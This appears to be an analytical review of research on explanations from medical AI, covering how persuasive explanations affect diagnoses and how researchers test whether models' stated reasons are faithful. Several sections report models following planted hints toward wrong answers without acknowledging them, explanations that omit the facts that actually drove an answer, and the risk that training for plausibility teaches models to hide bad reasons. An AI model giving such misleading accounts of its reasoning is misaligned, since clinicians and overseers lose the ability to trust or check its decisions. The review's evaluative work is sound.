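Xu, Wu and colleagues (*Do I Trust the AI?*, 2026) collected analyses of nine clinical cases from language models and physicians, and had 37 physicians score and rank them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 ranked highest, closely followed by senior specialists, and nearly all the models outranked physicians working outside their own specialty. This is good evidence that physicians approve of the models' work. But the evaluators read each analysis next to a reference answer, and their rankings don't show how they would have approached the patient themselves. The lay and physician ratings that Afolabi and colleagues collected have the same limit. Xu, Wu and colleagues could have used the same material to measure agreement between models and physicians, for example by comparing the questions they asked each patient.

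Agreement might still help persuade people, but the link may be weak. In the melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues, the overlap between the dermatologists' reasons and the model's correlated only slightly with the dermatologists' trust.

### Laypeople judging moles

Whether people change their answers is a better measure of persuasion than a rating. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this measure in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which reports two experiments, one with laypeople and one with primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. (Xuhai Xu led this study, and Yuansong Xu led the one on physicians' rankings.)

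In the first experiment, 623 laypeople each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed melanoma or a nevus. An image classifier also diagnosed every photograph, and the researchers chose the images so that it was right about ten and wrong about two. They randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of help:

- the classifier's diagnosis and its confidence, with no further explanation
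- the diagnosis with a heat map
- the diagnosis with three similar images that had the same label
- the diagnosis with a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images

Some participants made their own diagnosis first and then saw the classifier's, while others saw the classifier's from the start. Laypeople were right 69.7% of the time without help and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for each kind of help:

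| Help | All images | Classifier right | Classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations increased both the gain when the classifier was right and the loss when it was wrong, which means that people followed the classifier more often. If the explanations had helped people judge whether it was right, they would have increased the gain but reduced the loss. The extra loss compared with the bare diagnosis was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.035).

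Written explanations still came out best overall, because the classifier was right five times out of six. If it were right a fraction *a* of the time, written explanations would beat the bare diagnosis when

13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) > 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a)

which works out at *a* above about 0.58. This assumes that people would follow a worse classifier just as readily. It also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which no patient would accept.

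The researchers gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's label, but no information about how the classifier worked, and told it to explain the reason for that diagnosis to a layperson. So its explanations supported the label whether or not the label was correct. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual-looking but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the two halves of the mole had different shapes. According to Xu and colleagues, GPT-4V rarely invented signs, but it often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. This setup is close to the separate text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

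The quality of the explanations seems to have mattered little to laypeople. Three dermatologists scored each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the classifier was right, written explanations improved accuracy more than heat maps or similar images did, and this advantage was clearer among explanations the dermatologists scored low. The dermatologists agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 and 0.37), so the division between good and bad explanations is rough. Zewe adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic (*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article about the published version). That may be because a vague statement is harder to contradict by looking at the mole.

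GPT-4V's explanations may have persuaded the laypeople partly because they used reasons the laypeople had just learned to look for. Before the experiment, the laypeople read a tutorial on the ABCDE rule, a checklist for melanoma that includes asymmetry, irregular borders and multiple colors. The researchers told GPT-4V to follow the same rule. The participants never listed their own reasons, so there is no way to tell how much this agreement mattered.

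### Physicians judging skin diseases

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of a wide range of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. Without help, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, and the AI's suggestions raised this by about 21 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed with any kind of explanation.

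Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's errors. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, describes expertise as a firewall. But the physicians were right about one time in nine, so their accuracy could not fall much even if the AI misled them. A physician who switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis would not change the accuracy figures.

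The researchers also gave the task to 320 medical students, who are a fairer comparison than laypeople judging moles. More of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only on images that the AI also got right. This supports the idea that expertise protects people, but the measure doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. If the AI got two images wrong, a physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would miss both about 78% of the time, and so would usually count as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate to begin with, since less accurate people are more likely to meet the definition.

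Accounts of how explanations affected the physicians differ. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same ranking but adds that the difference was not statistically significant. The preprint supports both statements. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the diagnosis alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 21 points to a gain of about 4, so adding written explanations could have made physicians much less accurate or slightly more accurate. Digital Health Insights gives the same figures for the published version, so the accounts differ in emphasis and not because the result changed. The preprint's abstract is more misleading, because it describes a benefit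 to physicians whether or not the AI was correct. The detailed results show no significant benefit when the AI was wrong.

Columbia DBMI also reports that physicians deferred more when they saw a written explanation before making their own diagnosis. In the preprint, the share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when the explanation came first. But the 153 physicians were split across four kinds of help and two orders, leaving about 19 per group, so the difference is roughly four people. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy for physicians or laypeople. Xu and colleagues still recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, which seems sensible because it takes little effort.

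Written explanations may also have helped physicians judge when they were right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 with no AI. For laypeople, written explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the classifier was wrong.

Specialists may get more from explanations built on their own criteria. In the eye-tracking study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatologists' balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with a diagnosis alone to 82.7% when an explanation was added. Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. They always did the round with explanations second, so practice may account for some of the gain.

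### What patients and clinicians want explained

These experiments tested explanations that researchers had chosen. When researchers ask users what they want to know, the answer is often something else.

Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, interviewed 16 HIV care providers, including physicians, pharmacists and social workers, and showed them a mock-up of a tool that predicts whether a patient's treatment will stop controlling the virus. Participants looked first for the measures they already relied on, viral load and the count of CD4 immune cells, and their trust depended on finding them. They also wanted the tool to consider homelessness, money problems and family support, which they used in their own predictions.

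One clinician who was shown a mock-up said they would open the explanation only if the tool's risk level differed from their own judgment. Wu and colleagues infer that clinicians in general want explanations mainly when they disagree with the output. One person's guess about their own behavior is weak evidence for this, but the eye-tracking study fits the pattern, since dermatologists looked harder at an image when they disagreed with the model. If the pattern holds, clinicians will mostly read explanations when either they or the model is wrong. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation would do the most damage then, because it could lead a clinician to abandon a correct diagnosis.

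Other participants wanted explanations to help them decide what to do next. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from a lack of transport, they would fix that first. This use depends heavily on faithfulness, because the clinician would be solving the wrong problem if the model had relied on something else. It also depends on the factor being a real cause of the risk.

Patients may be more interested in what a model leaves out. In *Patient-Centred Explainability in IVF Outcome Prediction*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2025) analyzed four years of anonymous comments about a public tool that estimates the chance of having a baby through IVF, then ran a survey and interviews. Reiter reports in a blog post, *Patients want to know what information an AI model considers*, that users noticed the tool had no questions about obesity, endometriosis or polycystic ovary syndrome, and wanted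 to know whether they could still trust its prediction. A woman in a lesbian relationship might also be asked how many years she had been trying to conceive, which made no sense for her.

These users need to know why the developers left a feature out, which a list of feature weights can't show because it covers only the features in the model. Reiter suggests several possible reasons, such as evidence that the feature doesn't matter or a lack of good data about it. Of these two, only the first should reassure a patient with endometriosis. People who leave comments aren't a representative sample of patients, though, and the tool predicts an outcome instead of making a diagnosis.

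In *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, Ploug and Holm (2025) argue on philosophical grounds that a good explanation supplies what the person asking doesn't know. Their example, from the philosopher John Passmore, is that "All men are mortal" doesn't explain to an adult why Jones died, although it is true and undisputed. Ploug and Holm think that patients who question a diagnosis usually want to know how certain it is, why it isn't the disease they expected, or whether something has gone wrong. A suspicious patient may want a second opinion, which no explanation of the model can replace.

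They overstate their criticism of current methods when they describe most of them as explaining how a system works in general, since SHAP and LIME both explain individual predictions. Their point about surprise is stronger. A patient who expected a thyroid disorder won't learn from a list of weights for depression why the clinician ruled that disorder out.

### Should developers aim for plausibility?

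Some researchers think explanations should above all make sense to the people who use them. Miller argued that if a system's goal is to win people's trust, qualities such as simplicity may matter as much as how likely the explanation is to be true, or even more. Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2025) develop this view for health care in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*. They imagine a system that recommends a change in a drug dose and justifies it with SHAP values of +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function. A practitioner needs to know why the change makes clinical sense, and these numbers don't help much. Meske and colleagues therefore want systems to favor "contextual plausibility" over full technical detail where appropriate. They draw on theories of explanation and on fieldwork with six home-care nursing staff and six AI experts, so their evidence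 concerns what users need, not whether such explanations improve decisions.

The opposing view is that rewarding plausibility trains a system to hide its bad reasons. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) shows how this could happen in a model with two parts. A selector highlights some words in a text, and a predictor gives an answer based only on those words. Researchers usually call such highlights faithful because the predictor sees nothing else. Suppose developers train the selector to highlight the words people would highlight, then give it this film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector could base a negative verdict on "Iran" but pass on "disappointed", which would lead the predictor to the same verdict. The reader would then see a sensible reason instead of the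 prejudice that produced the verdict.

The example is invented, but Jacovi and Goldberg also found that real highlights can carry hidden information. They trained a separate classifier to guess models' decisions from the positions of the highlighted words, without the words. For one model of film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions, but nothing in its training prevented it from doing so.

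Rewarding plausibility also penalizes explanations that expose a fault. A heat map highlighting the snow that the husky classifier relied on would be accurate but look wrong. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025) presents a scheme for grading written explanations and cites Agarwal and colleagues' advice not to pursue plausibility because it might encourage deception. The scheme includes plausibility anyway, so that graders can mark down an explanation that rests on implausible evidence.

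Supporters of plausibility can reasonably reply that a clinician can test a medical argument against the patient, whatever the model computed. If the explanation is that the two halves of a mole don't match, a dermatologist can look at the mole. Meske and colleagues also want their explanations to complement technical ones, which developers would still use to check the model. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, laypeople made the most accurate diagnoses, on average, with written explanations.

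But this reply works only for readers who can check the argument. The laypeople gained by following a classifier that was usually right, and when it was wrong, they did worst with the same explanations. Meske and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to keep such explanations faithful and who is responsible when an understandable but flawed one leads to a bad decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg accept that faithfulness isn't enough. A highlight that signals the answer through the number of commas is faithful by the usual definition but useless to a reader. They therefore require an explanation to be accurate as readers will naturally interpret it. They propose that the model first predict from the whole text, then select words as evidence, and then check that those words alone give the same prediction. Readers can then take the highlights as evidence that supports the decision, without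 assuming that the model used nothing else.

Rizzo and colleagues consider faithfulness essential in biomedicine, and plausibility important but not indispensable. Developers could apply this by first discarding explanations that fail tests of faithfulness and then choosing the clearest of the rest. This would give users an explanation they can understand without rewarding the model for producing reasons that sound better than the ones it used.

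For the general public, Xu and colleagues recommend putting safety ahead of persuasiveness, by showing how uncertain the AI is or by replacing written explanations with similar images. Their results only weakly support the second suggestion. When the classifier was wrong, similar images did less harm than written explanations, but they still lowered laypeople's accuracy by 17.0 points, compared with 14.6 points for a diagnosis with no explanation.

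## Testing whether a model used the reasons it states

Researchers have three common ways to test whether a model used the reasons it states. Ablation deletes a finding from the case. A counterfactual input changes the finding, so that the example patient now sleeps well. A hint test adds something that shouldn't decide a diagnosis, such as "I think this is a thyroid disorder", and checks whether the model adopts the suggestion and whether its explanation mentions it.

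Ablation and counterfactual inputs can show that a stated reason had no effect on the model's answer, or that an unstated reason influenced it. A hint test can reveal only unstated reasons, but its result is easy to interpret because the researcher knows exactly what changed.

A model's answers vary from run to run, so a good test involves putting both versions of the question to the model many times and comparing the two distributions of answers.

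### Comparing what matters with what the model cites

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this idea into a score for faithfulness. Their method has six steps:

1. A helper model, GPT-4o, lists the separate facts in a question, such as the patient's age or vital signs. The researchers call these concepts.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the question for each concept, changing or removing that concept and leaving the rest alone.
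3. The model under test answers the original question and every rewritten one 50 times, with an explanation each time.
4. The researchers calculate each concept's causal effect, which is how far the answers shift when it changes.
5. GPT-4o reads the explanations and judges which concepts each one implies were influential. This gives a citation rate for each concept.
6. The researchers calculate the correlation between the causal effects and the citation rates. A faithful model often cites the concepts that matter and rarely cites the others.

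The causal effect is KL(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answers to the altered question (Q) and the answers to the original (P). If there are several altered versions, the researchers average over them. Suppose a model diagnoses depression in 90% of runs, but in only 50% when the lost job is removed from the question. The effect of the lost job is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

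The table gives invented results for all five facts about the example patient:

| Fact | Causal effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood | 0.30 | 100% |
| Poor sleep | 0.05 | 90% |
| Weight loss | 0.05 | 80% |
| Lost job | 0.51 | 10% |
| Mother's depression | 0 | 20% |

The correlation is −0.30, mainly because the explanations rarely cite the lost job, the fact that matters most. If they always cited it, the correlation would rise to 0.64.

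Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of each effect, so the researchers used a statistical model to pool information across questions, assuming that similar concepts have effects of similar size.

### Results on medical questions

Matton and colleagues tested three models, all now old, on 30 questions from MedQA, a public collection of medical licensing exam questions. For these questions, they only removed concepts, because it is hard to say what effect a small change in a clinical value should have. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% credible intervals overlap heavily, so the order may be due to chance, but none extends above 0.77.

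One question describes a 19-year-old woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice. She has anorexia, insists that she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. The question asks for the best long-term treatment. Here are some of the results for Claude:

| Fact | Causal effect | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refuses fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
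| Low blood pressure and slow pulse | 0.07 | 100% |
| Anorexia | 0.04 | 100% |

Her mental status on arrival had by far the largest effect, but it never appeared in Claude's explanations. When the researchers removed the words "alert and oriented", Claude's top answer changed from cognitive-behavioral therapy to inpatient psychiatric care. Matton and colleagues note that this may make medical sense, since an alert patient may be less likely to need a hospital bed. But a clinician who read the explanations would think the decision depended on her vital signs.

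Another question describes a confused man with a dangerously low body temperature and asks which of his drugs is responsible. The fact with the largest effect on Claude's answer (1.32) was that his apartment was cold because the windows had been open all night. Claude cited this fact in only 16% of its explanations.

Some explanations scored well. GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.95 when it was asked which artery was blocked in a man with a heart attack. It relied on the scan (an effect of 1.03), always cited it, and almost never cited anything else.

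Scores for single questions can be misleading, because a correlation depends on the relative sizes of the effects even when all of them are tiny. For the woman with anorexia, no removal had an effect above 0.04 on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o, so their scores of −0.07 and 0.13 on that question are probably mostly noise. The evidence for Claude's omission is more convincing because the effect was large and the citation rate was zero.

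### Deleting the evidence that a model quotes

Afolabi and colleagues tested three newer commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model answered 100 MedQA questions in up to five reasoning steps and supported every step with a phrase copied exactly from the question. The researchers then replaced one quoted phrase at a time with the word "redacted" and asked the question again. On average, the answer changed for only 10% to 12% of the steps.

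The researchers removed the evidence for a reasoning step and let the model reason afresh, although they describe this as removing the step itself. Often they may not have fully removed the evidence. In their example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, which suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. They blacked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still mentioned several hospital stays "due to his bacterial infections". Even a model that relied heavily on the infections would have had no reason to change its answer.

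Afolabi and colleagues also report that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, and consider this likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For ChatGPT-5, deletions corrected 31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones. But the model had got 92 questions right and only 8 wrong, so it lost the equivalent of about 4.6 right answers and gained about 2.5. Accuracy fell slightly for all three models, as we would expect if the quoted phrases were of some use.

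### Hints that models follow without saying so

The hint test gave a clearer result. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer:

| Model | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 0% |

Accuracy fell from about 90% to between 13% and 26%. Following the hint is understandable, since developers train these models to take users' statements seriously. But a clinician would see a medical argument for the wrong diagnosis, with no sign that the diagnosis came from the hint. The same could happen if a referral letter suggested a diagnosis.

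Claude chose the wrong option about 80% of the time whether or not it acknowledged the hint. Software identified acknowledgments by searching for set phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed subtler acknowledgments.

The researchers also tried a less obvious cue. They showed each model three solved questions in which the right answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different right answer. The models wrongly chose B only 1% or 2% of the time. None of them mentioned the pattern, but this omission doesn't make their explanations unfaithful, because the pattern hardly affected their answers.

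Laypeople's ratings are a poor substitute for such tests. In a separate part of the study, physicians rated ChatGPT-5's answers to patients' questions as much more complete than Claude's (4.19 against 3.24 out of 5), but laypeople trusted the two almost equally (3.98 and 3.91). Overall, laypeople rated the models similarly, though they found ChatGPT-5's advice easier to act on.

### Are the cited concepts necessary?

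*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* used a simpler test on six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model answered a question and listed the clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question in turn and counted it as necessary if the answer changed. Only 23.3% of the cited concepts were necessary by this measure.

In the study's worked example, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving the heart. Her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The question asks which finding is most likely on further evaluation. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. It cited five concepts:

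| Cited concept | Answer after removal |
|---|---|
| Abnormal features present at birth | Same |
| Heart defects | Changed |
| Mother's substance use | Same |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed |

Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the score is 3/5, or 0.60. But DiGeorge syndrome is the model's own diagnosis, and underactive parathyroid glands are essentially the answer it chose. Neither is a finding in the case, so it is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the description of the baby to test them. Without these two, the score is 1/3.

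Even the result for the heart defects is uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini's answer might have changed after any edit. In another part of the study, the researchers reworded the same question in three ways without changing the clinical details, and the model gave a different answer to one of the three versions.

The study also found that pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of their cited concepts, measured by the Jaccard score. It warns that agreement between models is therefore weak support for an answer. The warning is sensible, but a single model's lists of concepts also overlapped by only about 7% on average when it answered the same question repeatedly. Much of the gap between agreement on answers and overlap in concepts may come from differences in wording, or from picking a few concepts out of many.

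### A finding can matter without being necessary

A faithful explanation can score 0 on the test in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. For example, a model might diagnose depression whenever a patient has at least two of low mood, poor sleep and weight loss, and use no other information. If a patient has all three symptoms, an explanation that cites all three is faithful. But deleting any one symptom leaves the other two, so the diagnosis stays the same and the explanation would score 0.

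Matton and colleagues suspect this happened in their own data. Removing the word "anorexic" barely changed any model's answer, probably because the woman's refusal to eat and beliefs about her weight already implied an eating disorder.

Deleting several findings at once would help. In the example above, deleting any two symptoms would change the diagnosis. Testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, since ten findings allow 1,023 deletions and each needs many runs, but a researcher could at least delete all the cited findings together. All three studies suggest joint deletions as future work.

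Redundancy may also explain the most surprising result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. When models answered correctly, 21.2% of the concepts they cited were necessary, compared with 39.8% when they answered incorrectly. Cited concepts also seemed to matter less on easy questions. For MiniMax, one of the six models, 3.5% were necessary on easy questions and 38.2% on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions. A question is often easy because several findings point to the same answer, and then no single finding is necessary. The paper instead suggests that models get easy questions right through shortcuts and then make up clinical reasons.

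Unstable answers are another possible cause. An answer that varies between repeated runs will often change no matter what the researcher deletes, and it is also more likely to be wrong. When MedGemma, a medical model, gave its most common answer in fewer than 70% of repeated runs, deletions changed its answer 90% of the time.

Instability between runs could account for some of the headline figure. OpenBioLLM, a small medical model, gave its most common answer to an unaltered question in 73% of runs on average, so two runs would disagree at least 27% of the time. Deleting a cited concept changed its answer 28% of the time. If the deletion runs used the same settings, they may reveal almost nothing about that model's reasons. For MedGemma, two runs on an unaltered question would disagree at least 4% of the time, and deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23% of the time, so instability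 is unlikely to explain all of the changes.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart fairly easily. When all the cited findings are deleted together, the answer should stay the same if the model is using a shortcut and change if the findings are redundant. If the model is merely unsure, its answer should change about as often when nothing is deleted as when findings are deleted.

Researchers should also delete findings that the model didn't cite. If 23% of the cited findings were necessary but only 2% of the others were, the explanations would identify the evidence that mattered. If both figures were 23%, the explanations would be no better than a random list of findings. Matton and colleagues' method includes this comparison because it measures the effect of every concept, cited or not.

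Redundancy can make an important finding look unimportant, but it can't explain why Claude's explanations never mentioned a finding with a large effect.

### What a deletion leaves behind

Deleting a finding can also make a question unnatural. The word "redacted" mid-sentence is unusual in a patient's history, and a model might react to that word instead of the missing fact. Afolabi and colleagues cite earlier work that found little harm from such markers, but they acknowledge that they can't rule it out. Matton and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions to read normally. They checked 50 rewritten medical questions and found errors in 10%, such as an edit that missed one mention of a fact or changed a second fact.

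Deleting a symptom from a vignette can fail to reveal that a model relied on it, even if the edited vignette reads normally. If a vignette of depression no longer mentions poor sleep, the model may infer it anyway, because most patients with depression sleep badly. The diagnosis then stays the same, although the model did rely on poor sleep.

This substitution is explicit in models that use tables of data, because they need a value in every column. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* measured its effect on explanations in 307 people with mild cognitive impairment. The researcher hid up to four costly types of test result, such as brain scans and spinal fluid measurements, and filled the gaps in five ways. Depending on the method, the explanations gave 12% to 23% of the total weight to results the model never received. With all four missing, the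 share was 28% to 45%.

Because the real results were available, the study could also restore them to check the claims in the written explanations. When language models stated whether a missing test would change the prognosis, they were right in only 27% to 41% of cases. Checking each claim against the prognostic model and sending errors back for correction raised accuracy to 69% for the open-weight models and 99.9% for a proprietary one. This kind of test is useful in a clinic because a clinician may order a scan based on such a claim.

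Changing a finding is often better than deleting it. If the vignette says that the patient sleeps well, it doesn't leave the patient's sleep open to assumption. But the change must be realistic, and it can imply other differences in the patient. For example, a patient who still has a job may also seem to have fewer money problems.

Public exam questions pose a further difficulty because a model's training data may include them and their answers. A model that recognizes a question despite a missing finding would give the same answer because it never used the finding. It would also give the same answer if it filled in the missing finding from general knowledge, but then the finding did matter. A deletion test can't distinguish these cases, so new vignettes are safer than published ones.

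### Tracing a diagnosis inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal computations can look for the reasons there. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model made by Anthropic, where they worked.

The researchers first built a replacement model that imitates most of the original model but uses 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable idea. For a given prompt, they diagrammed which features activated which others on the way to the answer. The diagram is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing features in that model and checking whether the answer changed as predicted.

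In the main medical example, a woman 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure is 162/98 and her liver enzymes are slightly raised. Claude is asked which one other symptom to ask about, and its most likely answers are visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

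Features for preeclampsia were active in Claude, although the prompt never mentions the condition. The pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by the blood pressure, while the pain, headache and liver results contributed less. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

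This is stronger evidence than a deletion test could give, because it shows that the model had a specific diagnosis in an intermediate step and that this step affected the answer. Claude then wrote that the case strongly suggested preeclampsia. Although Claude gave this reason after the answer, it had used the reason to reach that answer.

Another example from Lindsey and colleagues was less clear. The prompt described a 45-year-old man who had been tired and breathless for a month and whose ankles swelled by evening. Claude suggested asking about chest pain and explained that the pain could indicate a heart attack or similar emergency. Features for such emergencies were active, but they received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had compared how likely chest pain was under different diagnoses or had been influenced by the danger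 of a heart attack.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. Even in those cases, they believe they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The preeclampsia example shows that a model can reach an answer through a recognizable diagnosis, but because it is a textbook case, we can't infer from it how often models do so in ordinary practice.

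### Does chain of thought explain an answer?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that nobody should treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation without further checks. They consider a chain of thought faithful only if each step matters to the conclusion, the conclusion depends on the reasoning, the text includes every critical cause, and the reasoning is sound. The last requirement is odd, since a model could reason badly and report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say they don't apply the requirement strictly, but they also describe all four as necessary.

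As part of their case, they cite hint tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. They also cite the tracing work, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the sum with other calculations. But when asked for its method, it described carrying the one, as taught in school.

Some researchers think language models' stated reasons may not fully match their computations because of how the models are built. A model performs many computations in parallel, but a written explanation has to present one thing after another, so it will usually leave something out. Several of the parallel computations can also lead to the same answer, so deleting a written step may not change it.

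The concern matters in medicine because many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought, with extra manual checks for high-stakes fields. In 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the reasoning being faithful.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They gave three small models hints on general-knowledge and science questions. By the usual hint test, at least 80% of the explanations were unfaithful. They then tested the same explanations in other ways. Replacing the written reasoning with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings. They also trained the models to forget individual reasoning steps. For one model, at least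 half of the explanations they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.

These results show that the written reasoning often affects the answer, but that is a weaker property than faithfulness. Suppose a hint says that the example patient has a thyroid disorder. The model writes that tiredness and weight loss point to the thyroid, and this text leads it to the hinted diagnosis. Replacing the text with dots might well change the answer, so the reasoning mattered, but a reader still couldn't tell from it that the hint prompted the argument. Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning which never mentions a hint can carry part of the hint's influence, and they count this in favor of chain of thought. For a clinician who wants to know why the model considered the thyroid, the finding is more a reason for caution, because the reasoning leaves out the hint.

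They also sampled several explanations per question and counted how often at least one mentioned the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for almost 90% of questions. This suggests that the model can report the hint, but a patient usually reads only one explanation. Even if only one explanation in ten mentioned the hint, 16 independent attempts would include at least one mention 81% of the time. More attempts made little difference when the hint was hidden in the formatting or in technical data, and the other two models stayed below 50% even for the professor's opinion.

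Chain of thought is easier to defend on hard problems. If a model can't solve a problem without writing out the steps, those steps are part of how it reaches the answer. Barez and colleagues accept that this can happen and recommend judging faithfulness task by task. A model might need written steps for a long case with conflicting test results, but it probably doesn't need them to recognize preeclampsia from a textbook description, since Claude 3.5 Haiku did that before writing any reasoning.

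In practice, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they want researchers to use several tests rather than hints alone. Barez and colleagues would keep using chain of thought to communicate and to monitor models, as long as anyone who presents it as an explanation also reports how they tested it.

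## Are people's stated reasons a sound yardstick?

People's explanations might fail the tests that researchers apply to models. Suppose a clinician says the example patient's weight loss pointed to depression, but would have made the same diagnosis without it. A model that also cites the weight loss matches the clinician's stated reason, but not how the clinician reached the diagnosis.

### Plausible reasons for one's own judgments

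Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. On this view, people explain a judgment by thinking about what would plausibly lead someone to it, not by remembering how they made it. They are right only if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

In their best-known study, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

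Another experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to a diagnosis from a vignette. Women read a long file about an applicant for a counseling job at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts: whether the applicant was described as attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident, and whether the participant expected to meet her. Each participant rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how much each fact had influenced each rating.

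Different participants read different versions, so the researchers could calculate the real effect of each fact by comparing average ratings with and without it. They also asked observers, who had not read the file, to predict how such facts would influence the ratings. The table shows the correlations:

| Quality rated | Participants' reports and real effects | Participants' reports and observers' predictions |
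|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants accurately reported what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers' predictions were just as accurate (0.98). People can easily guess that good grades make a person seem intelligent. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common theories about what influences such judgments. They proposed counting a person's report as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

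If they are right, people's explanations resemble those of the separate text generator that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about. People would be choosing explanations for their plausibility, and these would be faithful to their actual reasoning only by luck.

### How strong is the evidence?

The experiment with the job applicant is less decisive than it looks in the table. Each correlation covers only five facts, so the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.14 runs from about −0.85 to 0.91. The correlations also compare group averages, and because each participant read only one version of the file, nobody can calculate what influenced any one of them. Critics who reanalyzed the data with different statistical tests found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons.

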